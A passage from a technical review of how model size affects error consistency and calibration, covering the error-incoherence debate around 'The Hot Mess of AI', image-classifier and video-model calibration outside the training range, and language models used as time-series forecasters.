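Each model started from 4,096 positions and took 2,048 steps from each, with every step beginning where the last one ended. These runs were half as long as those in the training data, so the experiment tests how models handle their own errors, not whether they can go beyond the training length. The models' only input was the current position, so they had no record of earlier mistakes to imitate and self-conditioning couldn't occur. However, every mistake still changed where the next step began.

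Larger models predicted single steps better and followed the optimizer's path for longer. Bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so the largest models had the highest error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose during the run in every model. The smaller models eventually lost the path and stalled, which limited how far their final positions could spread.

Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM objects that the small models' bias shows a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

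The way variance was measured also makes the result hard to interpret. The models always chose the most probable token, so they would always take the same path from the same starting point. The variance therefore came from using different starting points, whereas on the multiple-choice questions it came from repeated attempts at the same problem.

This can make a consistent mistake look inconsistent. For example, in a one-dimensional version with the lowest point at 0, a model that always stops 0.2 short ends at −0.2 when it starts on the left and at +0.2 when it starts on the right. If it starts equally often on each side, its average final position is 0, so all of its error counts as variance. Even a perfect copy of the optimizer would have some variance, because an optimizer that takes steps of a fixed length generally overshoots the lowest point and then keeps moving around it.

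### Ensembling and reasoning budgets

Ensembling means combining several attempts into one answer. To measure its effect, Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times, giving a probability for every option each time. They averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32 attempts, then compared the averages from ten groups.

Variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts in a group, as statistical theory predicts for independent attempts, while bias stayed the same. With an invented bias² of 0.10 and variance of 0.30, the effect would be:

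| Attempts averaged | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.09 |

Ensembling, or averaging several attempts, removes most of the variance within the first few extra attempts, and the remaining error is almost all bias. It is also hard to use when a model acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

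Users can also set a reasoning budget, which roughly controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Larger budgets made models more accurate on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the finding that longer attempts were less consistent, because a larger budget lets a model reason more on every attempt, while the median split compares attempts that happened to be longer or shorter under the same budget. The difference in error-incoherence between longer and shorter attempts was much greater than the effect of the budget.

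Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because they give models more chance to notice and correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often "Wait" appeared in the Qwen3 models' reasoning. On GPQA, the count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence, and on MMLU, error-incoherence was higher where the word was more frequent. The count is a crude measure, since a model can write "Wait" without correcting anything.

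### The October 2026 re-measurement

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the raw multiple-choice data and traced the apparent effect of model size to how the metric averages answers.

In the size comparisons, each attempt produced a single letter. The metric gives that letter a probability of almost 1 and every other letter about 10^−12 rather than 0, to keep the log loss finite. It then takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities across attempts and rescales the means to add up to 1.

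Suppose a model answers A in 27 of 30 attempts and B in the other three. An ordinary average gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. The geometric mean is about 0.06 for A and 0.00000000002 for B, so after rescaling, A has a probability of almost exactly 100%, as if the model had always answered A. If A is correct, the bias is practically zero, and the three wrong answers all count as variance.

Graham and colleagues give simple approximations for this case. Let c be the share of attempts with the correct answer, m the share with the most common answer, and L = −ln(10^−12), or about 27.6:

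error ≈ (1 − c) × L

bias² ≈ (m − c) × L

variance ≈ (1 − m) × L

L cancels when variance is divided by error, so error-incoherence is about (1 − m) / (1 − c). The approximations give very different scores to two equally consistent sets of answers:

| | 27 correct, 3 wrong | 27 with the same wrong answer, 3 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.8 | 24.9 |
| Bias² | 0 | 22.1 |
| Variance | 2.8 | 2.8 |
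| Error-incoherence | about 1 | 0.11 |

In both cases the model gives something other than its usual answer three times in 30, and the variance is the same, but the total error differs. Graham and colleagues also ran invented answers through the original code. A model that was right in four of nine attempts, with the other five split three and two, got an incoherence score of 0.997. A model that gave each of three answers equally often scored slightly lower, at 0.940, although its answers were as scattered as they could be.

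Error-incoherence over a set of questions is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong attempts. A question that a model always gets wrong in the same way adds only to the number of wrong attempts, so a weak model with many such questions scores as coherent. As the model improves and starts to get them right, the number of wrong attempts can shrink proportionally faster than the number of differing attempts, which raises error-incoherence.

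Take two invented models that each answer ten questions 30 times:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it usually gets right | 4, each in 24 of 30 attempts | 9, each in 27 of 30 attempts |
| Questions it usually gets wrong | 6, with the same wrong answer in 24 attempts and the right one in 6 | 1, with the same wrong answer in 27 attempts and the right one in 3 |
| Accuracy | 44% | 82% |
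| Attempts that depart from the usual answer | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong attempts | 168 | 54 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The larger model changes its answer half as often, yet its error-incoherence is higher.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data:

- the entropy of a model's answers to each question
- how often two attempts at a question disagree
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer
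- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

The first three measures don't use the correct answer, so accuracy isn't part of their calculation. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The same was true on GPQA as a whole and on its hardest fifth. By these measures, larger models were more consistent even on the questions where *The Hot Mess of AI* found that error-incoherence tended to rise with model size.

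Using the Brier score would not remove the problem. If a model chooses between two answers and is right with probability p, its Brier error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore p, the model's accuracy.

### How much of the original result remains

The objection applies most directly to the size comparisons on multiple-choice questions. These comparisons still show that larger models make fewer errors, but a rise in error-incoherence isn't evidence that larger models contradict themselves more.

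Error-incoherence doesn't always rise with accuracy, though. On easy questions, it fell as models got larger. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute to that fall, although Hägele and colleagues assume there are none. If the key is wrong on a question, a strong model will give the same correct answer every time and be marked wrong. On easy questions, these cases could make up much of its remaining error.

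Differences in accuracy are much less likely to explain the finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions where they reasoned for longer. Lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. When the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same questions, accuracy was about equal. With the same number of wrong answers, error-incoherence can rise only if more attempts differ from the usual answer. The leading models also gave probabilities for all the options in the main analysis, so the approximations for single letters don't apply to them directly.

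The ensembling result also stands, because it concerns how variance shrinks when attempts are averaged. This objection doesn't affect the optimizer experiment either, because that experiment measured distances between positions, not letters. The different starting points are still a problem, though.

Error-incoherence can still help in deciding whether to run a model several times. A majority vote would probably correct all the errors of a model that gets a question right in 27 of 30 attempts, but it would correct none for a model that gives the same wrong answer 27 times. The two models are equally consistent, but their respective scores of about 1 and 0.11 reflect this difference reasonably well.

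Graham and colleagues also argue that a coherent model can give varied answers if it reads an ambiguous question in different ways or has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 short questions designed to avoid both problems and asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models each question 20 times. Another language model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Models averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Because the questions were short and the companies don't publish these models' parameter counts, this result doesn't show how size affects consistency on long tasks.

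Sohl-Dickstein and a co-author replied to RobertM's critique of *The Hot Mess of AI* in February 2026. Sohl-Dickstein stressed that their measure describes the relative contribution of variance to error, separately from how often a model is wrong. He considered the link between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust" and the link between intelligence and error-incoherence complex. His co-author agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. Neither reply addresses the geometric mean or the four alternative measures, which Graham and colleagues published eight months later.

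## Image classifiers and video models outside their training range

An image classifier takes one picture and gives a probability for each label on a fixed list. Because it makes a single prediction, researchers can distort the picture and measure how accuracy and confidence change without errors building up over a long output.

Larger image classifiers tend to be slightly worse calibrated on pictures like those they trained on. The largest comparison, from 2021, found that they were better calibrated under strong distortion in most model families, but a 2025 study of models trained from scratch found otherwise. Video models, unlike classifiers, produce sequences. In a controlled test with simple moving balls, larger video models were more accurate only on the kinds of motion they had trained on.

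### How temperature scaling works

A classifier computes a raw score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = exp(its score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all labels

T is the temperature, normally 1. As with language models, a higher T makes the probabilities more even. The highest-scoring label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling uses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images held back from training.

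The method corrects a model that is too confident or not confident enough on average, but the right correction depends on the pictures. Take an invented classifier with two labels that is equally confident about every picture in a set:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.48 | Confidence at T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88% | 95% | 88% | 70% |
| Blurred | 65% | 90% | 82% | 65% |

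No single temperature calibrates the model on both the clear and the blurred pictures. A temperature of 1.48 works for the clear pictures but leaves the model 17 points overconfident on the blurred ones. Raising it to 3.5 corrects the model's confidence on the blurred pictures but makes it badly underconfident on the clear ones.

### Wider networks and ensembles in 2019

Ovadia and colleagues measured this problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. This table shows the spread of the expected calibration error (ECE) over the distorted versions:

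| Pictures | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

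Each ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Temperature scaling helped throughout, but the ensembles did much better on the more damaging distortions.

Ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, so the advantage could have come from size alone. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in single networks, which roughly quadruples the number of weights. On CIFAR-10, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals under medium and strong distortion.

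Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from its first five members, which together have only slightly more weights than one of the wider networks. Training several networks therefore seems to have been a better use of the extra weights than widening one. But the comparison covered only one increase in size, on small networks and small images, so it is weak evidence about models that grow tenfold or more.

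### Larger families in 2021

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers. The families below cover a much wider range of sizes:

| Family | Design | Parameters (millions) | Largest relative to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | Convolutional (filters slide over the picture) | 26 to 937 | 37 times |
| SimCLR | Convolutional, pretrained without labels | 26 to 384 | 15 times |
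| MLP-Mixer | Neither filters nor attention | 60 to 590 | 10 times |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional, pretrained on social media hashtags | 88 to 829 | 9 times |
| EfficientNet-NoisyStudent | Convolutional | 8 to 67 | 8 times |
| ViT | Transformer | 87 to 633 | 7 times |

Parameter count is an imperfect guide to capacity here. ViT models cut a picture into square patches and treat the patches as a sequence. The version with 16-pixel patches has slightly fewer parameters than the one with 32-pixel patches, but it needs more computation and is more powerful.

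On ordinary ImageNet pictures, larger models made fewer errors but were slightly worse calibrated in every family except ResNeXt-WSL, where calibration also improved. In one ViT comparison, moving from the smaller model to the larger one cut the error rate from 19.4% to 11.8% and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.010 to 0.017, a much smaller change in absolute terms.

Minderer and colleagues confirmed this by calculating how much the difference would matter to someone who can reject low-confidence predictions, as when a doctor reviews an uncertain diagnosis. In their comparison of two BiT models, the larger, more accurate one was the better choice unless the user rejected more than about 70% of its predictions.

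They then tested the models on 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the distortion increased, but more slowly in larger models. As a result, the larger models in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones under strong distortion, whereas on clear pictures they were worse calibrated. This reversal was clearest after temperature scaling on clear pictures.

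Rescaling a model's confidence on clear pictures before testing it on distorted ones matters because its original bias can hide how much distortion affects its calibration. The EfficientNet models were underconfident on clear pictures, probably because of label smoothing, a training method that discourages probabilities near 100%. Distortion pushes most models towards overconfidence, so these models could look better calibrated as the pictures got worse. Suppose such a model is 75% confident and 85% accurate on clear pictures, then 67% confident and 65% accurate on distorted ones. The gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 2. Correcting the bias on clear pictures first would raise its confidence on the distorted ones to about 75%, which is 10 points above its accuracy.

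How researchers calculate ECE can also create a false trend. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 predictions into 100 groups of 400. If a group's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about two points by chance, and ECE counts a difference in either direction as error. With ten groups, the typical chance error is 0.6 points. This error is smaller for accurate models because many of their predictions are almost certainly right. For the BiT models, changing the number of groups alone reversed the relationship between accuracy and ECE.

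This bias inflates the ECE of less accurate models, so it can't explain why larger, more accurate models had a higher ECE on clear pictures, but it could have contributed to the reversal on distorted ones. However, Minderer and colleagues report that their findings held for other versions of ECE and were consistent with the Brier score and log loss.

### Why the two studies differ

Differences in accuracy may explain why the 2019 and 2021 results differ. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that on unfamiliar pictures, accuracy and calibration rose and fell together within each model family, sometimes closely enough to fit a power law. Their larger models also stayed more accurate. Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks, tested in 2019, were no more accurate than narrower ones under medium and strong distortion, so by this pattern one wouldn't expect them to be better calibrated either.

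The relationship resembles the one Henighan's group found for maths problems, where size helped on harder problems only by improving performance on the training problems. For image classifiers, however, the link is between accuracy and calibration on the same unfamiliar pictures, and a user without labels for those pictures can't measure either.

Size also can't explain the differences between model families. At the same accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, and neither changing a BiT model's size nor pretraining it on more images closed the gap. The smallest BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture makes the difference.

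### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent results are less favourable to larger models. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared models of different sizes trained from scratch and found that calibration tended to worsen as size increased, on both familiar and shifted pictures. It also compared two ViTs of the same size, one trained from scratch and the other fine-tuned from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large collection of pictures. The fine-tuned ViT was better calibrated, so the improvement came from pretraining.

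Most of the model families in the 2021 study were pretrained on large datasets, which may be why size looked more helpful there. A large model trained only on the target task may not have enough data to benefit from its extra weights. The BiT result is some evidence against this explanation, because about 230 times as much pretraining data left calibration unchanged. But that result was for undistorted pictures, and the pretraining methods also differ. An experiment that varied both size and pretraining on the same distorted pictures could show whether pretraining explains the difference.

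*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models stay much better calibrated than older ones on unfamiliar pictures. On one such test, their ECE was even lower than on familiar pictures, which would be expected if they are underconfident on familiar pictures, as the EfficientNet models were. The newer models also differ from the older ones in training and architecture, so this comparison can't show an effect of size.

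Prompt tuning can reduce calibration error in vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. *M-PFT* (2026) tested ways of tuning such a model's prompts on four kinds of unfamiliar ImageNet pictures, including sketches and artistic renditions. For classes used in tuning, average ECE was 3.92 percentage points without tuning and 2.03 with the best method. The experiment did not compare model sizes.

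Temperature scaling also depends on the labels used to fit the temperature. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used CIFAR-10 pictures, each labelled by about 51 people. Some pictures are ambiguous, so a well-calibrated model's probabilities should roughly match how people's labels are split. Temperature scaling normally uses only one label per picture, and the temperature that best matched people's labels was 1.26 to 1.32 times higher than the one fitted to single labels.

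Dogah tested three networks of 11, 25 and 44 million parameters. Using a single label worsened the Brier score only slightly more for the largest network (0.003) than for the smallest (0.002). Before any scaling, ECE on ordinary labels rose with size, from 0.034 to 0.036 to 0.043, in line with the slight decline in calibration that Minderer and colleagues found on clear pictures.

### Pictures as sequences of numbers

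A transformer can also generate pictures one token at a time, as a language model generates text. Henighan and colleagues trained such models on about 100 million pictures from the web. They reduced each picture to a small square and listed its pixels row by row. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and each number is a token. An 8 × 8 picture therefore takes 192 tokens.

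Doubling an image's resolution quadruples the number of tokens. A 32 × 32 image, still far too coarse for most uses, takes 3,072 tokens. At higher resolution, the model must relate pixels that are further apart in the sequence and predict many more numbers for the same scene.

Henighan and colleagues trained separate models at each resolution and fitted the log loss per token to the number of parameters N:

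| Resolution | Fitted loss per token | Fall in the second term with 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 3.12 + (N / 80)^−0.24 | 42% |
| 16 × 16 | 2.64 + (N / 280)^−0.22 | 40% |
| 32 × 32 | 2.20 + (N / 63)^−0.13 | 26% |

The constant, as in the formula for maths problems, estimates the loss that would remain however large the model became. It is smaller at higher resolution, presumably because neighbouring pixels in a finer picture are more alike. The second term is the loss that a better model could remove, and it falls more slowly with model size at 32 × 32 than at the lower resolutions.

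The difference is easier to see for whole pictures. Multiplying the second term by the number of tokens gives the avoidable loss per picture, in nats:

| Resolution | Tokens | 786,000 parameters | 403 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 192 | 21 | 5 |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 134 | 34 |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 901 | 401 |

The larger model is close to the best possible fit at 8 × 8, but at 32 × 32, using 500 times as many parameters removes only a little over half of the avoidable loss. These figures depend on the fitted constants, which are uncertain because the largest models were still improving.

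The smallest models, with around 10,000 parameters, did worse than the trend at resolutions above 8 × 8. Henighan and colleagues suspect that these models had trouble using position, because a 32 × 32 picture has 3,072 positions to distinguish. Models therefore needed a minimum size, as well as more training, to handle finer pictures.

Another way to handle finer pictures is to shorten the sequence. Henighan and colleagues used a separate network to compress 64 × 64 pictures into grids of codes, each drawn from a fixed list. This reduced each picture from 12,288 tokens to 256 or 1,024. For models using these codes, increasing the parameters tenfold removed 26% to 28% of the avoidable loss. The compression discards detail, so the losses aren't directly comparable with those for raw pixels.

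Henighan and colleagues tested each model only at the resolution it had trained on, so their results don't measure extrapolation to finer pictures. Their pixel models learned a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, so a model trained on 16 × 16 pictures would probably fail on 32 × 32 ones regardless of its parameter count.

On pictures from a different source, ImageNet, the models' loss fell smoothly as their size increased. But models with the same loss on the kind of picture they were trained on also had the same loss on ImageNet, regardless of size.

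As a visual check, the researchers gave 32 × 32 image models the top half of a picture and had them generate the bottom half. Larger models produced results that looked more realistic. Each model generated 1,536 tokens, building on its own output, but stayed within the training length. The researchers did not measure entropy calibration, so the experiment can't show whether a model's confidence drifts as it generates.

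### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Henighan and colleagues also trained models on 16-frame video clips, with 256 tokens per frame. Larger models had lower loss, and loss was lower for later frames because the model could use the real frames before them. From the trend, they estimated that a model would need around 10 trillion parameters to come within a few nats of the best possible prediction of the sixteenth frame. All test clips were as long as the training clips.

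Predicting real video is hard to score, since a scene can continue in many ways. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this by simulating scenes with only one correct continuation. They wanted to know whether a video model learns physical laws or only imitates its training clips, and they used three kinds of motion:

- a ball moving sideways at a constant speed
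- two balls colliding and bouncing apart without losing energy
- a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity.

The video models were diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a video. They work on all frames together, whereas an autoregressive model builds each frame on finished earlier ones. Each model received the first three frames of a 32-frame video, enough to determine each ball's speed, and generated the rest.

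The researchers trained models with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters from scratch, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Training from scratch ensured that the models had no earlier training on other speeds. The balls' speeds and sizes stayed within set ranges during training. The tests used new values, both inside and outside those ranges.

The researchers scored each video by locating each ball in every frame, calculating its speed and averaging the difference from the correct speed. Even a perfect video has an error of about 0.010 for the constant-speed ball, because locating a ball from its pixels isn't exact.

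Inside the training range, both size and data helped. The smallest model, trained on the fewest videos, had an error of 0.022, while the 310-million-parameter model trained on the most had 0.012, almost as low as the method can measure. Outside the range, the errors were far higher and followed no clear pattern:

| Parameters | Training videos | Error outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5 million | 30,000 | 0.433 |
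| 89.5 million | 300,000 | 0.328 |
| 89.5 million | 3 million | 0.358 |
| 310 million | 3 million | 0.427 |

With 3 million videos, the larger model did worse than the smaller one outside the training range, where its error was about 36 times as high as inside it. Kang and colleagues consider the variation between these scores random, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance. They also trained a 456-million-parameter model on the constant-speed task, and it did no better outside the range.

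Models that trained on and generated frames at 256 × 256 pixels had errors similar to those of models that used 128 × 128, so higher resolution didn't help either.

Accuracy within the training range became almost perfect, but errors outside it stayed high. The same happened in the parity experiments but not in the maths ones. As with parity, the models may have learned a shortcut instead of the rule.

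Kang and colleagues found signs of such a shortcut. When they trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions and then gave it a slow ball, the ball sometimes reversed direction after the first few frames. A ball in uniform motion never reverses, but the change made the video look more like a training example. In another test, a model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a red ball, a combination of colour and shape it had seen in training. The models matched new scenes to training examples mainly by colour, then by size, speed and shape.

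If a model works by finding a similar example, a larger one may reproduce that example more accurately and still get the new speed wrong. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that current video models reproduce regularities such as falling objects and flowing liquids, but that nothing forces their videos to obey physical laws.

These results warrant caution because even the largest model is small by current standards, and the sizes spanned only about a 14-fold range on most tasks. The training data of a model trained on huge amounts of real video would also cover a much wider range of speeds. Fewer requests would then fall outside that range, so the model could do well in practice without extrapolating any better.

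### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues had more success with scenes that combined familiar parts in new ways. They used a simulator in which eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, fall and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of the eight types, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten of these for testing.

The smallest training set had six combinations, chosen so that every pair of object types appeared together at least once. The larger sets had 30 and 60 combinations. Each combination had 100,000 videos, so the sets ranged from 600,000 to 6 million videos.

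People then checked the generated videos of the ten unseen combinations for physically impossible events. The share of videos with such events fell from 67% with the smallest training set to 10% with the largest. Larger training sets had both more videos and more combinations, so either could explain the improvement. When training included 60 of the 70 combinations, a test scene closely resembled several training scenes. The drop reflects the training data and doesn't measure the effect of model size.

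Every part of a new combination lies within the training range, so a model that imitates examples could plausibly assemble the scene from pieces of old ones. Such a model has no example to copy for a speed above the fastest in training.

### Videos longer than the training clips

Neither Henighan's group nor Kang's generated videos longer than the training clips. A common way to make longer videos is a rollout, in which a model generates a clip, uses its last few frames to start the next one, and repeats. A 32-frame model that starts from three frames adds 29 frames each time. Errors in one clip carry over to the next, even if the model generates all the frames within a clip together.

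The results for single clips suggest how size might affect rollouts. In an invented example, a ball starts 0.06 below the highest speed in the training data, and a model makes it slightly faster in each new clip. If a small model adds 0.01 each time, the ball reaches the limit after six clips. If a larger model adds only 0.002, the ball reaches it after 30, so the rollout lasts five times as long. Beyond the limit, both models have to predict motion at speeds they were never trained on, where Kang and colleagues found large errors at every size.

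Real rollouts could fail sooner, because generated frames may also become blurred or discoloured, which would take them outside the training range too. They could last longer if the errors cancel out. Testing this would require models of several sizes trained the same way, each generating videos many times longer than its training clips.

Such a test should also measure confidence, since the error in speed measures only accuracy. One way would be to generate many videos from the same three frames and compare the balls' speeds. When the ball is unusually fast, widely varying speeds would give the user some warning that a video may be wrong, but the user would get no warning if all the videos showed nearly the same wrong speed.

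## Number series predicted with more digits and further ahead

A language model needs more tokens to forecast a number series, such as hourly electricity demand, when it predicts more values or gives each value to more digits. Higher resolution had the same effect for the image models. In forecasting, "horizon" means the number of steps ahead, not the length at which a model starts to fail.

Larger models usually forecast a little better, even on unfamiliar kinds of series. There is little evidence that this advantage grows as they forecast further ahead, and size has had only a small effect on calibration.

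### How each digit narrows a forecast

Suppose a language model writes 0.472, giving the 4 a probability of 0.8, the 7 a probability of 0.5 and the 2 a probability of 0.2. Each digit selects one tenth of the interval that remains:

| Digits written | Width of interval | Probability | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 0.472 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 80 |
| 0.4726, if all ten last digits are equally likely | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 80 |

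The density is the probability divided by the width. Each extra digit makes the width ten times smaller, so it multiplies the density by ten times that digit's probability. A fourth digit that the model can't predict has a probability of 0.1, which leaves the density at 80. If the model had given the 6 a probability of 0.3, the density would have risen to 240, and with a probability of 0.02 it would have fallen to 16.

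Exact-match scoring would treat the fourth digit very differently. The chance of writing exactly the right number falls from 8% to 0.8%, although the forecast is as good as before. Density avoids this problem, and its logarithm is easy to compute for n digits:

ln(density) = ln(probability) + n × ln(10)

For 0.472, the log density is −2.53 + 6.91 = 4.38, so the log loss is −4.38. This loss can be negative because a density, unlike a token's probability, can exceed 1.

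Writing digits in order also makes values near round numbers harder to predict. For a value near 0.5, a model must first output a 4 or a 5, then follow a 4 with a high digit or a 5 with a low one. Using more digits per value leaves room for fewer past values. With one token per digit and a comma after each value, a 4,096-token context window holds 1,024 three-digit values but 819 four-digit ones.

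### Language models as forecasters in 2023

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, used this scheme to get forecasts from ordinary language models without further training. GPT-3 normally splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, so they put spaces between the digits. LLaMA models already read one digit at a time, and the spaces made their forecasts worse. The researchers sampled about 20 continuations of each series and took the median at each step as the forecast.

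The study compared four OpenAI models, four LLaMA models and three LLaMA-2 models on eight public series, using log loss and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). CRPS measures how far the whole predicted distribution is from the outcome. If a forecast is a single number, its CRPS is its absolute error.

Both scores generally improved with accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Gruver and colleagues conclude that larger models generally forecast better, though they plotted the scores against MMLU accuracy, not parameter count. They also tuned the sampling temperature between 0.2 and 0.8 for the smaller LLaMA-2 models but set it to 1 for the 70-billion-parameter one, which could have affected the CRPS. Because both scores combine accuracy and calibration, the comparison can't show whether larger models were better calibrated.

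GPT-4 had a higher CRPS than GPT-3, and its calibration on noisy series was much worse. Gruver and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback caused this, but GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage in the test. The researchers couldn't make it read one digit at a time, and they couldn't tune its settings because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities. They also used top-p sampling at 0.8, which narrows forecasts regardless of how a model was trained.

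LLaMA-2 allows a fairer comparison because its base and chat versions split numbers into tokens the same way. The chat versions typically forecast worse than base models of the same size, which is consistent with the effects of post-training on confidence in answers. Larger chat models still tended to forecast better than smaller ones.

The eight series were public, so the models might have seen them in training. To check, the researchers tested GPT-3 on three series recorded after its training data ended: traffic in Istanbul, a share price and Turkish power use. GPT-3 matched or beat the standard methods on the last 30 values of each. This is reassuring about GPT-3, but it doesn't show whether memorization contributed to the differences between model sizes.

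Only the largest LLaMA-2 model was tested at a longer horizon. When the horizon doubled from 96 to 192 steps, the model's performance relative to the other methods fell a little, mostly on electricity and traffic data. All these language models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Digit distributions for series with known rules

The true probabilities for a real series, such as a share price, are unknown, so calibration has to be estimated from many outcomes. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) instead simulated series from known rules and compared the model's whole distribution for the next value with the true one.

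In one system, the next value is 3.9x(1 − x), where x is the current value plus a small random disturbance. The disturbance shifts the next value more where this curve is steep, so a good forecast needs a different spread for each current value. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters learned both the average and the spread from the numbers in its prompt.

The researchers rescaled every series so that its values had three digits. When the model reads 472, a single pass gives the probabilities of all ten first digits, of the second digits after a 4, and of the third digits after 47. These probabilities cover 28 intervals, which are narrow near 472 and wide elsewhere. To divide the wide intervals, the researchers' algorithm, Hierarchy-PDF, substitutes other digits and runs the model again.

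A full distribution requires all 100 possible pairs of first digits, and each extra digit of precision multiplies that number by ten. The algorithm saves work by reusing calculations for text the runs share and by dividing only high-probability intervals.

For systems with random behaviour, Liu and colleagues measured the error with the Bhattacharyya distance:

distance = −ln(sum of √(true probability × predicted probability))

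The distance is zero if the distributions are identical. If two outcomes are equally likely and the model predicts 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.053.

In most systems, the error fell roughly as a power law as the prompt grew to about 1,000 values. For two kinds of random walk, it stopped falling after about 100. Liu and colleagues note that a random walk keeps wandering to new values, while the other systems keep returning to the same range. Old values in a random walk may therefore be of little use to the model. Every test had the model predict one step ahead from true earlier values, so these results show the effect of longer inputs rather than longer forecasts.

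Size made little difference to the kinds of rule the models could learn. Liu and colleagues compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models on Markov chains, which jump between states with fixed probabilities. The larger model sometimes had a lower error, but longer prompts didn't help either model much on chains with nine or more states. The prompts may well have contained enough information to estimate the probabilities roughly by counting, since a nine-state chain makes about 110 jumps from each state in 1,000 steps.

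Liu and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter model's predicted spread was most accurate at a temperature of 0.7, which suggests that its unadjusted forecasts were too wide. They don't compare the best temperature across model sizes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar series

Forecasting far ahead and forecasting an unfamiliar series are separate problems. A model trained on traffic data is still working with a familiar subject when it forecasts traffic 700 hours ahead. Tomorrow's hospital admissions are only a day away, but they may follow patterns absent from the model's training data.

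Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, studied models that train on many kinds of time series so that they can forecast new ones. They trained transformers with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters on 17 billion values from 39 datasets, then tested each model on held-back data from those datasets and on unfamiliar series from other datasets.

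Log loss fell with model size at a similar rate on familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. Percentage error fell faster on the unfamiliar ones. On familiar data, the trained models beat exponential smoothing, a simple old method that gives recent values the most weight, but they needed about 3 million parameters to beat it on unfamiliar data.

Models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data, as in the maths experiments of Henighan and colleagues, but this depended on the model's design. When Yao and colleagues trained two published designs, Moirai and Chronos, on the same data, the designs' special features mostly helped on familiar series and made increasing model size less useful on unfamiliar ones.

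The exact rates of improvement are less reliable than the general trend. Yao and colleagues report the lowest error that each model reached during training, measured on random samples of the test data, so some of these errors may be low by chance. The exponent for log loss also depends on the units, because measuring a series in units a tenth as large adds 2.3 to every log loss, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

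### Forecasting models released in several sizes

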